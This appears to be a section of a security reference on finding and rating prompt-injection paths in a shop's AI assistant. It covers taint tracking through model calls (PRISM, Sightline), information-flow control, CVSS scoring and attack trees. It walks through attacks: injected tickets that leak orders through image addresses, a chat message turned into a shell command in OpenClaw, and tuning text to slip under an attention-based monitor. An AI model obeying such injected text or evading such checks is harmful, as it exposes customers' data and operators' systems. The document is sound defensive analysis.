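The main argument for output filters is that they check the result, whatever route the attack took. An injection can arrive in a chat message, an old ticket or white text in a PDF, and in each case a filter may catch a leaked address without recognising the attack. It can also catch accidental leaks, such as a reply that quotes another customer's phone number from an old ticket.

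The filter checks only the text that passes through it. Zhang and colleagues list other ways for sensitive data to leak, including retrieval that ignores document permissions. The shop's log also receives every reply. If the filter saves the replies it blocks, it creates another collection of personal data that the shop has to protect.

Critics of output filters object that they act last and have to infer meaning. By the time the filter runs, the model has already received data it shouldn't have, and if the filter is wrong, nothing else will check the reply's content. Defenders can answer that a filter is meant to be one of several layers. In Unit 42's test, the model and the output filter together stopped between 117 and 122 of the 123 attacks, but those attacks came from a fixed public list, and an attacker who adapts would probably do better. Some filters match exact values instead of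 inferring meaning, such as a search for a fictitious customer's name or a comparison with the confirmed order, although rewording can defeat these too.

Once the shop has restricted the order lookup, the public chat needs a filter less. A filter is more useful in the staff console, where employees are allowed to see every order. If an employee asks the assistant to draft an email to a customer, an injection in the ticket could add someone else's address to the draft. A filter can compare the draft with the recipient's own orders before the email goes out.

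## Tracing which inputs can reach which outputs

The shop's table has 13 points where data enters or leaves the assistant, and the analyst marked six kinds of sink. That makes 78 pairs to check, though not all are connected. Taint tracking narrows them down by marking untrusted data and following the mark through a program to see which sinks it reaches. It works well on ordinary code but fails at the model call.

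### Taint tracking on ordinary code

The search box from the beginning of this reference needs three lines of code:

```
term = request.args["q"]
query = "SELECT * FROM products WHERE name = '" + term + "'"
rows = database.execute(query)
```

The first line is a source, so the tool marks `term` as tainted. The second line builds `query` from tainted text, so `query` becomes tainted too. The third line passes `query` to a sink, and the tool reports a path. If the developer switches to a parameterised query, the text of the command no longer depends on `term`, and the tool stops reporting the path.

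Real programs spread such a path over many functions. *TaintP2X* (He, Wang and colleagues) describes a common way to follow it. When one statement in a function sets a variable and a later one uses it, the tool draws an edge from the first to the second. It then works forward from the sources, marking each function that receives tainted data, and backward from the sinks, marking each function whose data can reach them. A function with both marks may lie on a dangerous path, so the tool checks whether an unbroken chain of edges runs through it.

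When a program calls a library whose code the tool can't read, the analyst supplies a data-flow summary, a short statement of which inputs affect the result. For a function that converts text to uppercase, the summary is that the result contains the input, so the taint carries over. For a function that only counts characters, the analyst may decide that the result is clean.

### Why the model call breaks it

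A model call needs a data-flow summary too, but nobody can write one by reading code. Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Reachability Across the NL/PL Boundary*, write the call as

o = M(T[p₁, …, pₙ]).

T is the prompt template, p₁ to pₙ are the values that the application code inserts into it, M is the model and o is its output. In the kettle request, these values include the customer's message, the retrieved passages and the text of the invoice. The code shows that all of them go into the prompt, but not which of them affect the output. Which values affect the output can also depend on the template. An order number typically appears unchanged in a tool call for the order lookup, but has no effect on an answer about opening hours.

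One simple choice is never to mark the result of a model call as a source. According to Xu and colleagues, the widely used tools CodeQL and Semgrep do this, so they miss every path that runs through the model. They would miss the attack on Vanna described earlier, in which a visitor's sentence ended up as program code. The other simple choice is to treat every output as tainted by every input. This misses none of these paths but raises many false alarms. In a test on 353 pairs of an input value and a sink, 243 of the 353 alarms were false.

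### Detectors that treat the model's output as a source

LLMSmith, presented in *Demystifying RCE Vulnerabilities in LLM-Integrated Apps* (2023), was an early tool for finding paths from a prompt to code execution. It combines a light analysis of source code with tests of running applications. *A Survey on Large Language Model (LLM) Security and Privacy* (2023) reports results from what appears to be its first version: 13 flaws in six software frameworks, 12 of which let an attacker run code. Of 51 applications tested, 17 were vulnerable, 16 to code execution and one to SQL injection.

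TaintP2X (He et al., 2026) covers more kinds of sink and doesn't need to run the application. It starts with a list of 97 source functions, which return model output, and 236 sink functions. Developers often wrap a model call in a function of their own, so a language model reads the surrounding code and adds these wrappers to the sources. After the taint analysis, a language model discards paths where the prompt is fixed text that outsiders can't influence, and paths that include an effective check.

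TaintP2X found 27 of 35 known flaws, including four of the five in Vanna. LLMSmith found 17, and AgentFuzz, a tool that tests running agents, found seven. The comparison is a little unfair to LLMSmith and AgentFuzz, because neither could set up and run many of the programs.

He and colleagues then scanned 4,772 popular Python projects. The taint analysis alone produced 263 candidate paths, of which 168 were false alarms. After the language model discarded the paths it judged harmless, 114 remained, 36 of them false alarms. The paper's totals for real paths differ slightly, but its final count is 101 paths in 75 projects. Of those paths, 74 lead to functions that run code or commands. The team reported 40 paths to the developers, who confirmed seven and fixed five.

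Two of these cases show that a path from input to output can be exploitable even if it includes a check. An add-on for ComfyUI, a program for building image workflows, ran Python code that a model had written, after screening it for a list of forbidden functions. The list omitted another way of opening files, which the researchers used to write to the disk. gpt-engineer checked that a file path started with the permitted folder, but too early to stop path traversal. A tool that treated either check as effective would have left a real attack out of its results.

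Flaws of this kind are rare but serious. *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (Ma, Rong and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 2,888 flaws in open-source software for language models and found only 41 that an attacker can't exploit without the model's involvement. Twenty of these ended with the program running code or expressions the model had written, seven with database queries, seven with actions by an agent, four with unsafe display of a reply and three with faulty parsing. About half of the 41 had the highest severity rating. An analyst should therefore run ordinary taint tracking first, since it doesn't require knowing what the model does. But a company's own application may have a different mix of flaws from these shared components, and the shop's image leak belongs to one of the smaller groups.

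### PRISM: a summary for each value in the prompt

TaintP2X only asks whether an outsider can influence the prompt at all. If so, it treats the whole output as tainted. PRISM, the method that Xu and colleagues propose, asks separately for each value in the prompt whether it affects the output. Since nobody can follow the computation inside the model, PRISM compares what went in with what came out. It first distinguishes five levels of preservation:

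| Level | What the output keeps | Example in the shop |
|---|---|---|
| 4, lexical | The exact words | An order number appears in a tool call |
| 3, semantic | The meaning in other words | "The lid is cracked" becomes "the lid arrived damaged" |
| 2, compressed | The main points | A long complaint becomes a two-sentence summary |
| 1, signal | A decision, score or category | A complaint becomes the label "urgent" |
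| 0, absent | Nothing | A file name has no effect on the answer |

It also distinguishes three forms of output: ordinary language, structured data such as JSON, and things a program can execute, such as code, SQL or a command in a tool call. The form matters because a command in a tool call may run, while a sentence about the same command does no harm in a program that only displays it.

From these two dimensions, the researchers derived 15 labels, such as "Paraphrase Rewrite" and "Binary Decision". They then read 200 real examples and added ten more, which gives 25. A value can have several labels at once. If L(p) is the set of labels for a value p, the rule is

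reach(p) is true unless L(p) ⊆ N,

where N contains four labels: "Ignored", "Missing Context", "Missing Capabilities" and "Policy Refusal". In other words, a value counts as unused only if all its labels show that the model ignored it, lacked what it needed to use it, or refused. One other label is enough to make it reachable, and so is a failure to classify it. The output is tainted if at least one value is both tainted and reachable.

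Three language models assign the labels, and PRISM keeps those that at least two of them support. The rule depends on these labels being accurate, so if the models wrongly decide that the output ignored a value, PRISM drops a real path.

### How well PRISM works

The researchers collected 8,119 pairs of a value and an output from open-source Python programs. To fill each blank in the prompts, they had an agent infer a plausible value from the surrounding code, and then they ran the prompts. The three models agreed well on the labels, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.77 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). In 93% of the pairs, the value reached the output.

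In the sink test, three reviewers judged whether an attacker who controlled the value in each of the 353 pairs could influence what reached the sink, and decided that the attacker could in 110. PRISM first applied its labels, and a language model then traced the code from the output to the sink. The counts below are calculated from the published rates and use each method's best result.

| Method | Real flows found, of 110 | False alarms | F1 |
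|---|---|---|---|
| Treat every output as tainted | 110 | 243 | 47.5% |
| One language model judges the whole path | 75 | 54 | 62.8% |
| PRISM, then a language model for the code | 103 | 39 | 81.7% |

The labels probably explain only a small part of this large improvement. They rule out just 7% of the values in the full collection, too few to explain the drop from 243 false alarms to 39. Most of the gain seems to come from splitting the task, so that the second model only has to read code. In a separate test, adding only the labels shortened the code that an analyst would have to read before a model call by just 1.1% on average across 295 files, because most files contained nothing to cut.

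The labels also describe ordinary values, while the reviewers' question was about an attacker. A model may ignore a harmless file name but obey one that contains an instruction. Four of the 30 pairs labelled "Ignored" were real flows. An analyst using PRISM should therefore repeat the labelling with hostile values in the blanks before removing a path from her list.

### From a message to a command in OpenClaw

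Xu and colleagues did use hostile values in a test on OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that can run commands on its user's computer. One of the flaws, CVE-2026-22175, works like this:

1. An attacker's message contains a command that uses BusyBox, a program that bundles many small Unix tools, to start a shell and read the file where Linux stores password hashes.
2. OpenClaw puts the message into a blank in its prompt.
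3. The model turns the message into a tool call that asks OpenClaw to run the command.
4. OpenClaw checks the command against those the user has approved permanently. The check doesn't recognise that BusyBox is starting a shell, so the command gets through.
5. OpenClaw passes the command to `spawn()`, the function that starts programs, and the contents of the file leak.

Ordinary taint tracking can follow every step except the third. In the vulnerable version, PRISM labeled the message "Content Expansion" because the model had produced an action from it. The message was therefore reachable, and the path to `spawn()` was complete. In the repaired version, the model refused, so the label was "Policy Refusal", which broke the path.

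The researchers tried to reproduce all of OpenClaw's closed prompt-injection reports on two models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Only six of the attacks still worked, because training had made the models resist the rest. PRISM flagged all six vulnerable versions and cleared all six repaired ones. A language model working without the labels missed two vulnerable versions and raised one false alarm.

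With 12 correct answers out of 12, the true error rate could still be as high as 25% by the 3/n rule given earlier. A more basic problem is that PRISM cleared the repaired versions because the model ignored or refused the attack in the test. The same code might respond differently to another wording or with another model. A refusal therefore shows only that one attack failed, whereas an analyst can rely on a repair that stops the command in conventional code.

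### Sightline: evidence from inside the model

PRISM's labelling is also slow. A second team, led by Xu, developed Sightline, which replaces the labelling models with a measurement. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Sightline* that one labelling model takes about 13 seconds and costs about four cents for each value, while Sightline processes a whole call in 0.12 to 0.20 seconds.

Sightline measures attention. Most language models are transformers, networks that compute each token with many parallel components called attention heads. Each head gives every earlier token a weight, and the weights add up to 1. The head then gathers information from those tokens in proportion to the weights. The attention that a head pays to a value S in the prompt is the sum over its tokens,

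m(S) = Σ aᵢ for all tokens i in S.

In a transformer, attention is the only operation that moves information between tokens. Xu and colleagues prove that if no later token attends to a value, directly or through other tokens, small changes to that value can't affect the output.

It would be convenient if a very small weight proved that the output hardly depended on a value. It doesn't, because the content of the value helps to set the weight. Suppose a head gives a value the weight

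a = 1 / (1 + e^(−βu)),

where u depends on the content and β on how sharply the head reacts. With β = 20 and u = −1, the weight is about 0.000000002. If the content changes so that u = 1, the weight rises to almost 1 and the output can change completely. An ordinary program has the same effect when it contains a rule such as "if the message mentions a refund, call a manager". A message without that word leaves no trace in the result, yet it decided that no manager was called.

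A large attention weight doesn't prove that a value affected the output either, since a head can attend to a value without using it. Methods that measure how sensitive the output is to a tiny change contain a factor of 1 − p, where p is the probability of the chosen token. When p is 99.9%, the signal almost vanishes, even if the value determined the choice. Removing a value and checking whether the output changes doesn't work when the prompt contains a second copy, for example because a customer pasted an earlier email into the chat.

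Sightline therefore scores each value with a simple statistical model instead of using a fixed cut-off for attention. The model learns from labelled examples which patterns across all the heads indicate that the output used a value.

### Calibration to a 1% miss rate

The next step is to decide how low a score must be before Sightline discards a value. Xu and colleagues group programs into families, each consisting of a repository and its copies, and draw one value that really reached the output from each family. With n families and an acceptable miss rate α, they sort the scores and use the one in position

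k = ⌊α(n + 1)⌋,

counting from the lowest. With 1,000 families and α = 1%, k is 10, so the threshold is the tenth-lowest score. If a new program resembles the old ones, its score is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking. The chance that Sightline wrongly discards a real flow is then at most 10 in 1,001.

The researchers tested Sightline on four open models and 2,103 families that were not used to train it. It missed about 1% of real flows, as intended, and removed between 43.9% and 65.6% of the spurious ones, depending on the model. The best competing method for each model removed between 22.4% and 37.7%. When they calibrated Sightline on a different collection of programs, it still removed 43.8% to 60.1%. They also planted unique names, words, numbers and web addresses in prompts, and Sightline reported all 476 cases in which the output repeated the planted value.

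Only 12% to 14% of the values in the test failed to reach the output, so removing about half of them takes 5% to 9% of all values off the analyst's list and, as with PRISM, leaves most of it.

The shop rents its model and can't see the attention weights, but it could give the recorded prompt and reply to an open model and measure attention there. In the tests, this was about as accurate as measuring attention in the model that wrote the reply.

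### What an average is worth against an attacker

The 1% is an average over calls like those used for calibration, which came from ordinary programs and had values that a language model inferred from the code. An attacker chooses what text to send, so it doesn't come from that distribution. If one kind of input makes Sightline miss a flow, the attacker can send that kind every time, and the miss rate for those messages could be as high as 100%.

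An attacker would also know which cases to target. In an analysis on one model with the miss rate set to 5%, Sightline missed 10.1% of real flows in the fifth of cases where the model was most certain of its output. Short decisions, such as whether to approve a refund, often fall into this group. Since Sightline works with open models, an attacker can run a copy and rewrite his message until it scores below the threshold. Xu and colleagues did not test this attack.

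An injection has to receive some attention to work, and in the ordinary data for one model, every real flow received at least 1% of the attention in 11 or more heads. An attacker might find it hard to keep his text effective with much less attention than that. But nobody has shown that it's impossible, and the researchers' example with β = 20 shows that the attention mechanism itself doesn't prevent it.

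The shop could sensibly use Sightline to decide which paths to examine first, or to find flows in its logs after an incident. It shouldn't use a low score as a reason to let a tool call through.

### Enforcing the labels while the service runs

A running service can also attach such marks to its data and act on them, which is called information-flow control. An integrity label records whether an outsider could have written or influenced a piece of data, and a confidentiality label records who may read it. When the service combines several pieces, the result gets the strictest label of each kind. Conventional code checks the labels before each tool call. If untrusted data may have influenced a call that would change something or send data out, the code blocks the call or asks a person.

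Fides, a system by Costa, Köpf and colleagues, tracks both kinds of label. CaMeL, by Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, separates the sequence of steps from the untrusted data. It fixes the steps using the user's request, so an email or web page can supply values for a step but can't add a new one. Neither system needs to recognise an injection, so unusual wording gives the attacker no advantage, but both need correct labels and a policy that covers every dangerous call.

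The drawback is label creep, in which everything the model writes after a ticket enters the prompt counts as untrusted, even replies that didn't use the ticket. The application resends the whole conversation each time, so the label stays until the conversation ends. Calls that the employee wanted then fail along with the attacker's.

Xu and colleagues measured how many unnecessary labels Sightline could remove on AgentDojo, the benchmark of injection attacks on agents. They replayed 120 steps in which an agent had called a tool and set the acceptable miss rate at 5%. Sightline removed half of the unnecessary labels, compared with 38.3% for the next-best method. Under a policy like that of Fides, none of the 34 calls that carried out an attack got through. The policy would also have stopped all 34 with every label left in place, so this result shows only that removing labels didn't let any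 of these attacks through. By the 3/n rule, the true share that would get through with Sightline could be almost 9%, and higher against an attacker who adapts. The team counted labels, not completed tasks, so the test doesn't show how much more work an employee could get done.

How much the shop would lose depends on how its employees phrase their requests. Suppose an employee asks the assistant to summarise a ticket and then close it. A strict Fides-style policy would block the second step or require confirmation, because the model had already read the ticket. CaMeL could allow the step because it came from the employee. But if she asks the assistant to do whatever the customer wants, the steps have to come from the ticket, and neither system can allow that without a person's approval. A confirmation button would probably be acceptable for the handful of actions in a small shop, but an agent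 that performs hundreds of steps on its own would lose much of its purpose if a person had to confirm them.

Every message in the public chat comes from an outsider, so all of them would get the same integrity label. The shop needs confidentiality labels there, and those only help if the application code can identify the customer.

### From an old ticket to an employee's browser

The image leak described earlier starts with an email and ends with a request from an employee's browser to the attacker's server. A tool that analyses source code stops tracking the email almost immediately, because one program stores it as a ticket and another reads the ticket later. In the second program's code, the text appears to come from the shop's own database. The analyst has to mark that read as an untrusted source herself, using the column in her table that records who can write each piece of data.

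The ticket then goes into the prompt for a summary. For an ordinary complaint, PRISM would probably assign labels such as "General Summarization" and "Keyword Echo", so the ticket reaches the reply. The staff console's Markdown converter can turn part of that summary into a web request, so the analyst has to treat Markdown as something a program executes, however it looks to a reader. None of the 11 values labeled "General Summarization" in the researchers' sample reached a sink, but this doesn't justify giving the path a low priority. The confirmed flaws in that sample involved code, commands, database queries, web requests from a server and unsafe loading of data, and none involved a browser.

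This path needs a second mark, for confidentiality. If the ticket makes the model look up another customer's order, the result enters the prompt marked as confidential. The untrusted text can then determine the server in the reply's image address, and the private data fills the rest of the address. Either mark alone would justify a closer look, and a reply that carries both can send private data to an attacker's server.

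The model can't reliably break the path, so the analyst looks for a point after the model where the path can be broken. If the converter loads no images from replies, the address never triggers a request. She can confirm this by reading the code, and it holds for every ticket and every model.

### From a chat message to another customer's order

In the public chat, a visitor's message reaches the order lookup through a tool call. PRISM would assign a label from its highest level because the model copies the order number exactly. Conventional code then checks the number's format and inserts it into a parameterised query. A taint-tracking tool would treat the query as safe and drop the path.

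That is correct for SQL injection, but the lookup still returns any customer's order. Most taint rules check whether untrusted data controls an operation, and here the operation is the one the developers intended. The analyst finds the gap by tracing backward from the chat window, which anyone can read, through the reply and the prompt to the order database, which holds everyone's addresses. She finds no code along that path that checks whether the person asking owns the order.

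*Detecting Data Leaks in Multi-User LLM Apps* (Sen and Liu, 2026) is a research proposal for automating this kind of search. Its method analyses the source code for places where different users' data overlaps, treats the model as a black box and checks the results by running tests. The postcode condition suggested earlier would break the path.

The order record also contains a delivery note that a customer wrote. The note enters the prompt for the second model call, so a complete trace has to pass through the model twice. PRISM predicts that its method will work on such chains if the analyst labels each call in turn, but doesn't test this. If a method misses 1% of real flows at each call, and the misses are independent, it misses 1 − 0.99², or about 2%, of the flows that pass through two calls. If an agent makes 20 calls in a row, the method would miss about 18% of the flows that pass through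 all of them.

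## Rating the severity of each gap

The shop's analyst has found two serious attack paths. A visitor's message can retrieve any customer's order, and a stranger's ticket can send order data out through an employee's browser. Her table also lists smaller gaps, and the shop can't close them all in the same week. Scoring methods can help her decide where to start by combining the harm an attacker could do with the difficulty of doing it, but none of them works well for an attack that succeeds once in fifty attempts.

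### Damage divided by effort

Manadhata and colleagues, who defined the attack surface in terms of entry and exit points, also proposed a way to measure it. Counting the points would be misleading, they argue, because attackers are more likely to use a function that runs with an administrator's rights than one that doesn't. They give each point a ratio, its damage potential d divided by the effort e that an attacker needs to use it, and add up the ratios in three groups:

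⟨ Σ d/e for methods, Σ d/e for channels, Σ d/e for data ⟩.

Methods are functions that take data in or send it out, channels are connections such as network sockets, and data means stored items, such as files, that both the attacker and the system can use. A method's damage potential depends on its privileges, a channel's on its protocol, and a data item's on its type. The attacker's effort depends on the access rights they must first obtain.

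Suppose the analyst assigns 10 points of damage for access to every order or to the prompt template, and 2 for access to the attacker's own order. For effort, she assigns 1 point if anyone can connect, 5 if the attacker needs an employee's login, and 10 for a developer's login.

| Method | Now | With the order lookup restricted in the chat |
|---|---|---|
| Public chat | 10 / 1 = 10 | 2 / 1 = 2 |
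| Staff console | 10 / 5 = 2 | 10 / 5 = 2 |
| Admin page | 10 / 10 = 1 | 10 / 10 = 1 |
| Sum | 13 | 5 |

The drop from 13 to 5 suggests that the restriction is worth making, but the 5 means nothing by itself because the analyst made up the points. Manadhata and colleagues intend the metric for comparing versions of one system, or different systems that do the same job, such as the two mail servers and two FTP servers they measured.

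The staff console's low ratio is misleading, because an attacker can reach the console without a login by emailing customer service. The metric can count this route in the data group, but only if the analyst remembers to list the ticket store there. Manadhata and colleagues found no tool that could trace indirect entry points through source code, so their measurements are also too low.

Their measure of effort also covers only access rights. An injection that works every time gets the same ratio as one that works once in a thousand attempts, if both arrive through a chat that requires no login.

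### Three ratings with CVSS

CVSS, the system used to score the parser flaws described earlier, rates one flaw at a time. FIRST's *CVSS v3.1 Specification Document* defines its metrics, each with a few fixed values.

| Metric | What it describes | Values |
|---|---|---|
| Attack vector (AV) | How close the attacker must be | Network 0.85, adjacent network 0.62, local 0.55, physical 0.20 |
| Attack complexity (AC) | Whether success depends on conditions the attacker can't control | Low 0.77, high 0.44 |
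| Privileges required (PR) | What rights the attacker needs beforehand | None 0.85, low 0.62, high 0.27 (the last two are higher if the scope changes) |
| User interaction (UI) | Whether someone else has to do something | None 0.85, required 0.62 |
| Scope (S) | Whether the harm extends to a component with its own access rules | Unchanged or changed |
| Confidentiality, integrity, availability (C, I, A) | How much of each the victim loses | High 0.56, low 0.22, none 0 |

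The formulas are in NIST's *CVSS v3.1 Equations*. Exploitability is

E = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI.

With B = 1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A), impact is 6.42 × B if the scope is unchanged, and

7.52 × (B − 0.029) − 3.25 × (B − 0.02)¹⁵

if it changes. The score is the sum of exploitability and impact, multiplied by 1.08 if the scope changes, capped at 10 and rounded up to the next tenth. If the impact is zero, the score is zero.

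| Gap in the shop | Metrics | E | Impact | Before rounding | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typed text exposes all orders | AV:N/AC:L/PR:N/UI:N/S:C/C:H/I:N/A:N | 3.887 | 3.993 | 8.510 | 8.6 |
| An attachment that staff open contains a hidden instruction | AV:N/AC:L/PR:N/UI:R/S:C/C:H/I:N/A:N | 2.835 | 3.993 | 7.374 | 7.4 |
| Typed text, after the shop limits the lookup to the customer's own orders | AV:N/AC:L/PR:N/UI:N/S:U/C:L/I:N/A:N | 3.887 | 1.412 | 5.299 | 5.3 |

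In CVSS, scores from 7.0 to 8.9 are high and those from 4.0 to 6.9 are medium. In the last row, an attacker can still get something minor, such as the wording of the prompt template.

These scores depend on several judgements. The analyst counts the scope as changed in the first two rows because the flaw is in the assistant but the harm falls on the order database. If she treated both as one application, the first score would be 7.5. The attachment might also contain a false guarantee that leads an employee to approve a replacement. If she counted this as a small loss of integrity, the second score would rise from 7.4 to 8.2. She should record her reasons with each score so a colleague can disagree with a particular choice.

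### Attacks that succeed only sometimes

Attack complexity is the only metric in the base score that could reflect how often an attack works, and it has just two values, low and high. Low means the attacker can expect repeatable success. An injection that works on 1% of attempts could fit either value, depending on how many attempts the attacker gets. With a limit of 20 requests an hour, a visitor to the public chat can make 480 attempts in a day. If the attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would be 99%, so "low" is the right choice there. Someone who emails tickets has fewer chances, because an employee may notice a series of strange complaints, so "high" would be defensible.

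Choosing "high" would lower the typed-text score from 8.6 to 6.8 and the attachment score from 7.4 to 6.1. The reduction is the same whether the attack works half the time or once in ten thousand attempts. NIST also gives an optional factor for the maturity of the attacker's code, but it can lower the score by at most 9%.

According to INCIBE's *Measuring the severity of vulnerabilities*, raters using CVSS 3.1 assume that the attacker knows the target's weaknesses and default defences, and they count only the consequences of a successful attack. Both rules suit a conventional flaw that works every time, but they leave out the success rate of prompt injection, which operators try to lower by choosing a more resistant model or adding a classifier.

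OWASP is developing the AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) to cover what CVSS leaves out for AI agents. According to Spektion's *AI Security*, AIVSS combines a CVSS 4.0 score with a score for the agent's abilities, a multiplier for current threats and a factor for existing defences. OWASP bases the agent score on ten factors. One is non-determinism, which, according to AI Era's *OWASP AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS)*, means that a flaw appears inconsistently and is harder to detect.

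An unreliable attack would therefore get a higher score in AIVSS and a lower one in CVSS. Both scores are reasonable, because such an attack takes the attacker more work but is also harder for the operator to reproduce and to confirm as fixed. Neither system records the success rate.

According to the security company Lakera, an early version of AIVSS averaged the CVSS and agent scores before adjusting for current threats. If an assistant with one read-only tool had a CVSS score of 8.6 and an agent score of 2, the average would be 5.3. A gap open to every visitor would then look moderate only because the assistant has few abilities. OWASP now calls its design an "amplification formulation" and warns about treating ranks as measured quantities.

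Until a better system exists, the analyst can write the measured success rate next to the CVSS score, for example "8.6; 3% on one attempt, 20% within 15 attempts". She should add the version and the date, because a model update can change the rate without changing the score.

### Attack-defence trees

An attack-defence tree shows how several steps lead to one goal and which defences could stop each step. The shop's tree for stolen orders has two branches:

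```
GOAL: read other customers' orders (either branch is enough)
|
+-- ask for them in the public chat
|
+-- use the staff console (every step, in this order)
      1. put an instruction into a ticket or an attachment
      2. wait for an employee to ask for a summary
      3. have the employee's browser send the data out
```

*Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (Nagaraja and Bahsi, 2026) calculates a score for an attack tree from CVSS exploitability. Where any branch is enough, it takes the highest value, because the attacker will choose the easiest branch. Where the attacker needs every step, it takes the lowest, because the attack is only as easy as its hardest step. It adds the impact once, at the goal, so that no step counts twice.

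The paper applies this method to a healthcare assistant. An attacker who wants to alter medical advice first needs control over what reaches the model, for example through a stolen login or malware on a clinician's computer. The five ways it lists to gain that control have exploitability scores between 2.07 and 3.89. The injection itself also has an exploitability score of 3.89, and the impact score is 3.60, so the attack path scores 7.5.

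In the shop's tree, the chat branch has an exploitability of 3.887 and the console branch 2.835. The goal takes the higher value and scores 8.6. If the shop adds the postcode condition to the chat's order lookup, only the console branch remains, and the goal still scores 7.4. The tree shows that an attacker can still reach the same data through the console, whereas a list of separate flaws would show one repair completed.

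Taking the lowest value fits poorly when each step succeeds only sometimes. If employees ask for summaries of half of all tickets and an injection works in 2% of those summaries, the injection works for 1% of tickets. A third uncertain step would lower the chance further, but the tree's score would not change unless that step were harder than the others.

Nagaraja and Bahsi also rate the complexity of the final step by the majority rating of the steps that can prepare for it. If an attacker has two easy ways to get text to the model and three hard ones, the final step is rated hard. The score of a path like the one in the healthcare example then falls from 7.5 to 5.9, although the attacker would still use an easy way. Nagaraja and Bahsi count a tie as hard and call this conservative, but counting it as easy would be more cautious for a defender.

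For attacks without a score of their own, the paper borrows the metrics of a similar published flaw. Direct and indirect injection end up with identical values. The paper cites an earlier study by Bahar and Wazan, which found that CVSS 3.1 scores different attacks on language models too similarly.

Nagaraja and Bahsi use a simpler scheme in their companion study of the same assistant. They rate each risk's likelihood and impact from 1 to 5, based on its most plausible path, and multiply the two ratings. A likelihood scale from "rare" to "almost certain" can account for a success rate. But multiplication gives a rare catastrophe (1 × 5) the same score as an almost certain nuisance (5 × 1), so the analyst should report both ratings.

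### When an open input is dangerous

A public text box has the worst value for all four exploitability metrics. Anyone on the internet can reach it, an attempt takes little effort, and the attacker needs neither a login nor anyone's help. The model then acts on the text with the service's privileges, which in the shop include reading every order.

Unscanned uploads get the same four values and also expose the parser. If the shop's PDF library had a flaw that let an attacker run code with all the application's rights, the flaw would score 9.8. This score is hypothetical, since nobody has found such a flaw in the library. If an isolated parser handled one file at a time, the same flaw might only interrupt the service briefly and score 5.3.

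But exploitability alone doesn't make a gap severe, because a flaw without impact scores zero. Suppose the shop had a second assistant that could read only the public help articles, had no tools and displayed its replies as plain text. An attacker who took complete control of it would learn only what was already on the website, but could still make it write something embarrassing or use up the shop's token budget. If the spending limit then shut the assistant down for everyone, the loss of availability would score up to 7.5, but CVSS has no metric for the money spent on tokens.

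An uploaded file is also a smaller risk if an isolated program reads it, only the person who sent it sees the answer, and the shop deletes the file afterwards. The risk grows if an employee asks the model about the file, so the console can be a serious gap even though the public can't log in to it.

### Least privilege, closed exits and confirmation

Least privilege means giving each part of a system only the rights its task requires. Restricting the chat's order lookup lowers the first score from 8.6 to 5.3. The smaller loss of confidentiality alone would lower it to 5.8. Exploitability stays at 3.887, so an injection is as likely to work as before, but the attacker gets much less from it, regardless of how the model behaves.

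Nagaraja and Bahsi wouldn't capture this benefit in their scores, because they keep the impact fixed when they add a defence. They treat role-based access rules as a requirement for higher privileges, which lowers the score of one step in their hospital example from 2.84 to 1.23. This makes sense for a clinician with a login, but the visitor to the shop's chat has no login.

In its 2026 list, OWASP similarly tells developers to assume that attackers will eventually get past the model's instructions, and to limit the model's tools and permissions, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026). The trade publication SC Media reports that OWASP also warns against relying only on hidden instructions to control who may do what, which is how the shop controls its order lookup.

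Preventing replies from sending data to outside sites protects the staff console, where employees need access to orders. If replies there load no images and contain no links to outside sites, a successful injection can still put another customer's order in a summary, but the employee who reads it is already allowed to see that order. No confidentiality is then lost through the browser. Blocking only the images would leave the score at 7.4, because a malicious link would still work. The link needs one more click than the image, but CVSS has no higher user-interaction value for the extra click.

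Closing these exits does little in the public chat, because the attacker reads the reply himself.

When a person has to confirm an action, Nagaraja and Bahsi change user interaction from "none" to "required". This would lower the typed-text path's score from 8.6 to 7.4, but the reduction would be meaningless if the visitor who made the request also confirmed it. Confirmation could help more in the staff console, where an employee summarising a complaint about a kettle would have reason to refuse a lookup of somebody else's order. That path's score would stay at 7.4, however, because it already requires an employee to ask for the summary. How much confirmation helps depends on how carefully employees read the prompt, which CVSS doesn't measure.

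### Meta's Rule of Two

In October 2025, Meta published the Agents Rule of Two, a design rule that limits an agent to at most two of three properties in one session: processing untrusted input, having access to private data or sensitive systems, and being able to change something or communicate with the outside. If an agent needs all three, it needs human supervision or some other reliable check. The rule resembles Willison's warning about combining private data, untrusted text and a way to send data out, but Meta's third property also includes actions such as closing a ticket.

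The staff console has all three properties. It reads strangers' tickets, can look up every order, and displays replies in a browser that contacts other servers. The shop can remove the second by not letting the model look up orders when it summarises a ticket, or the third by stopping the browser from contacting other servers when it displays a reply.

The public chat is harder to rate. It reads untrusted text and has access to private data, but it can't change an order, and if the shop has blocked images, it replies only to the person typing. A developer might count only two properties and approve the design, which could let any visitor read every order. The shop should count a reply as outside communication whenever an untrusted person will read it.

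A service with only two of the properties can still be dangerous. An assistant that reads customers' emails and can close tickets may have no access to private data, yet one malicious email could make it close hundreds of complaints. The rule is good for finding the worst combinations before anyone has calculated a score.

### OWASP's 2026 ranking

Ratings like these are predictions that the analyst can compare with published records. OWASP (2026) describes testing its experts' opinions for the latest LLM Top 10 against a collection of 7,714 real incidents, of which it classified 6,639. The experts' vote accounts for about 75% of the ranking. The table also shows how often each 2025 category appears in 100 security advisories that Shifat and colleagues labelled by hand.

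| Risk | Rank in 2025 | Rank in 2026 | Of 100 advisories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 1 | 1 | 18 |
| Sensitive information disclosure | 2 | 2 | 17 |
| Supply chain | 3 | 4 | 44 |
| Data and model poisoning | 4 | 5 | 7 |
| Improper output handling | 5 | 10 | 12 |
| Excessive agency | 6 | 3 | 20 |
| System prompt leakage (2026: hidden context exposure) | 7 | 8 | 0 |
| Vector and embedding weaknesses | 8 | 9 | 1 |
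| Misinformation | 9 | 7 | 0 |
| Unbounded consumption | 10 | 6 | 17 |

Prompt injection ranks first on OWASP's list because of the vote. Infosecurity Magazine reports that it wouldn't be in the top ten if OWASP had used incidents alone. This is possible because the vote counts for 75% of the total score. If the vote and the incidents were each scored from 0 to 1, a risk with the best vote and no incidents would get 0.75. A risk with the most incidents would need a vote score above two thirds to overtake it.

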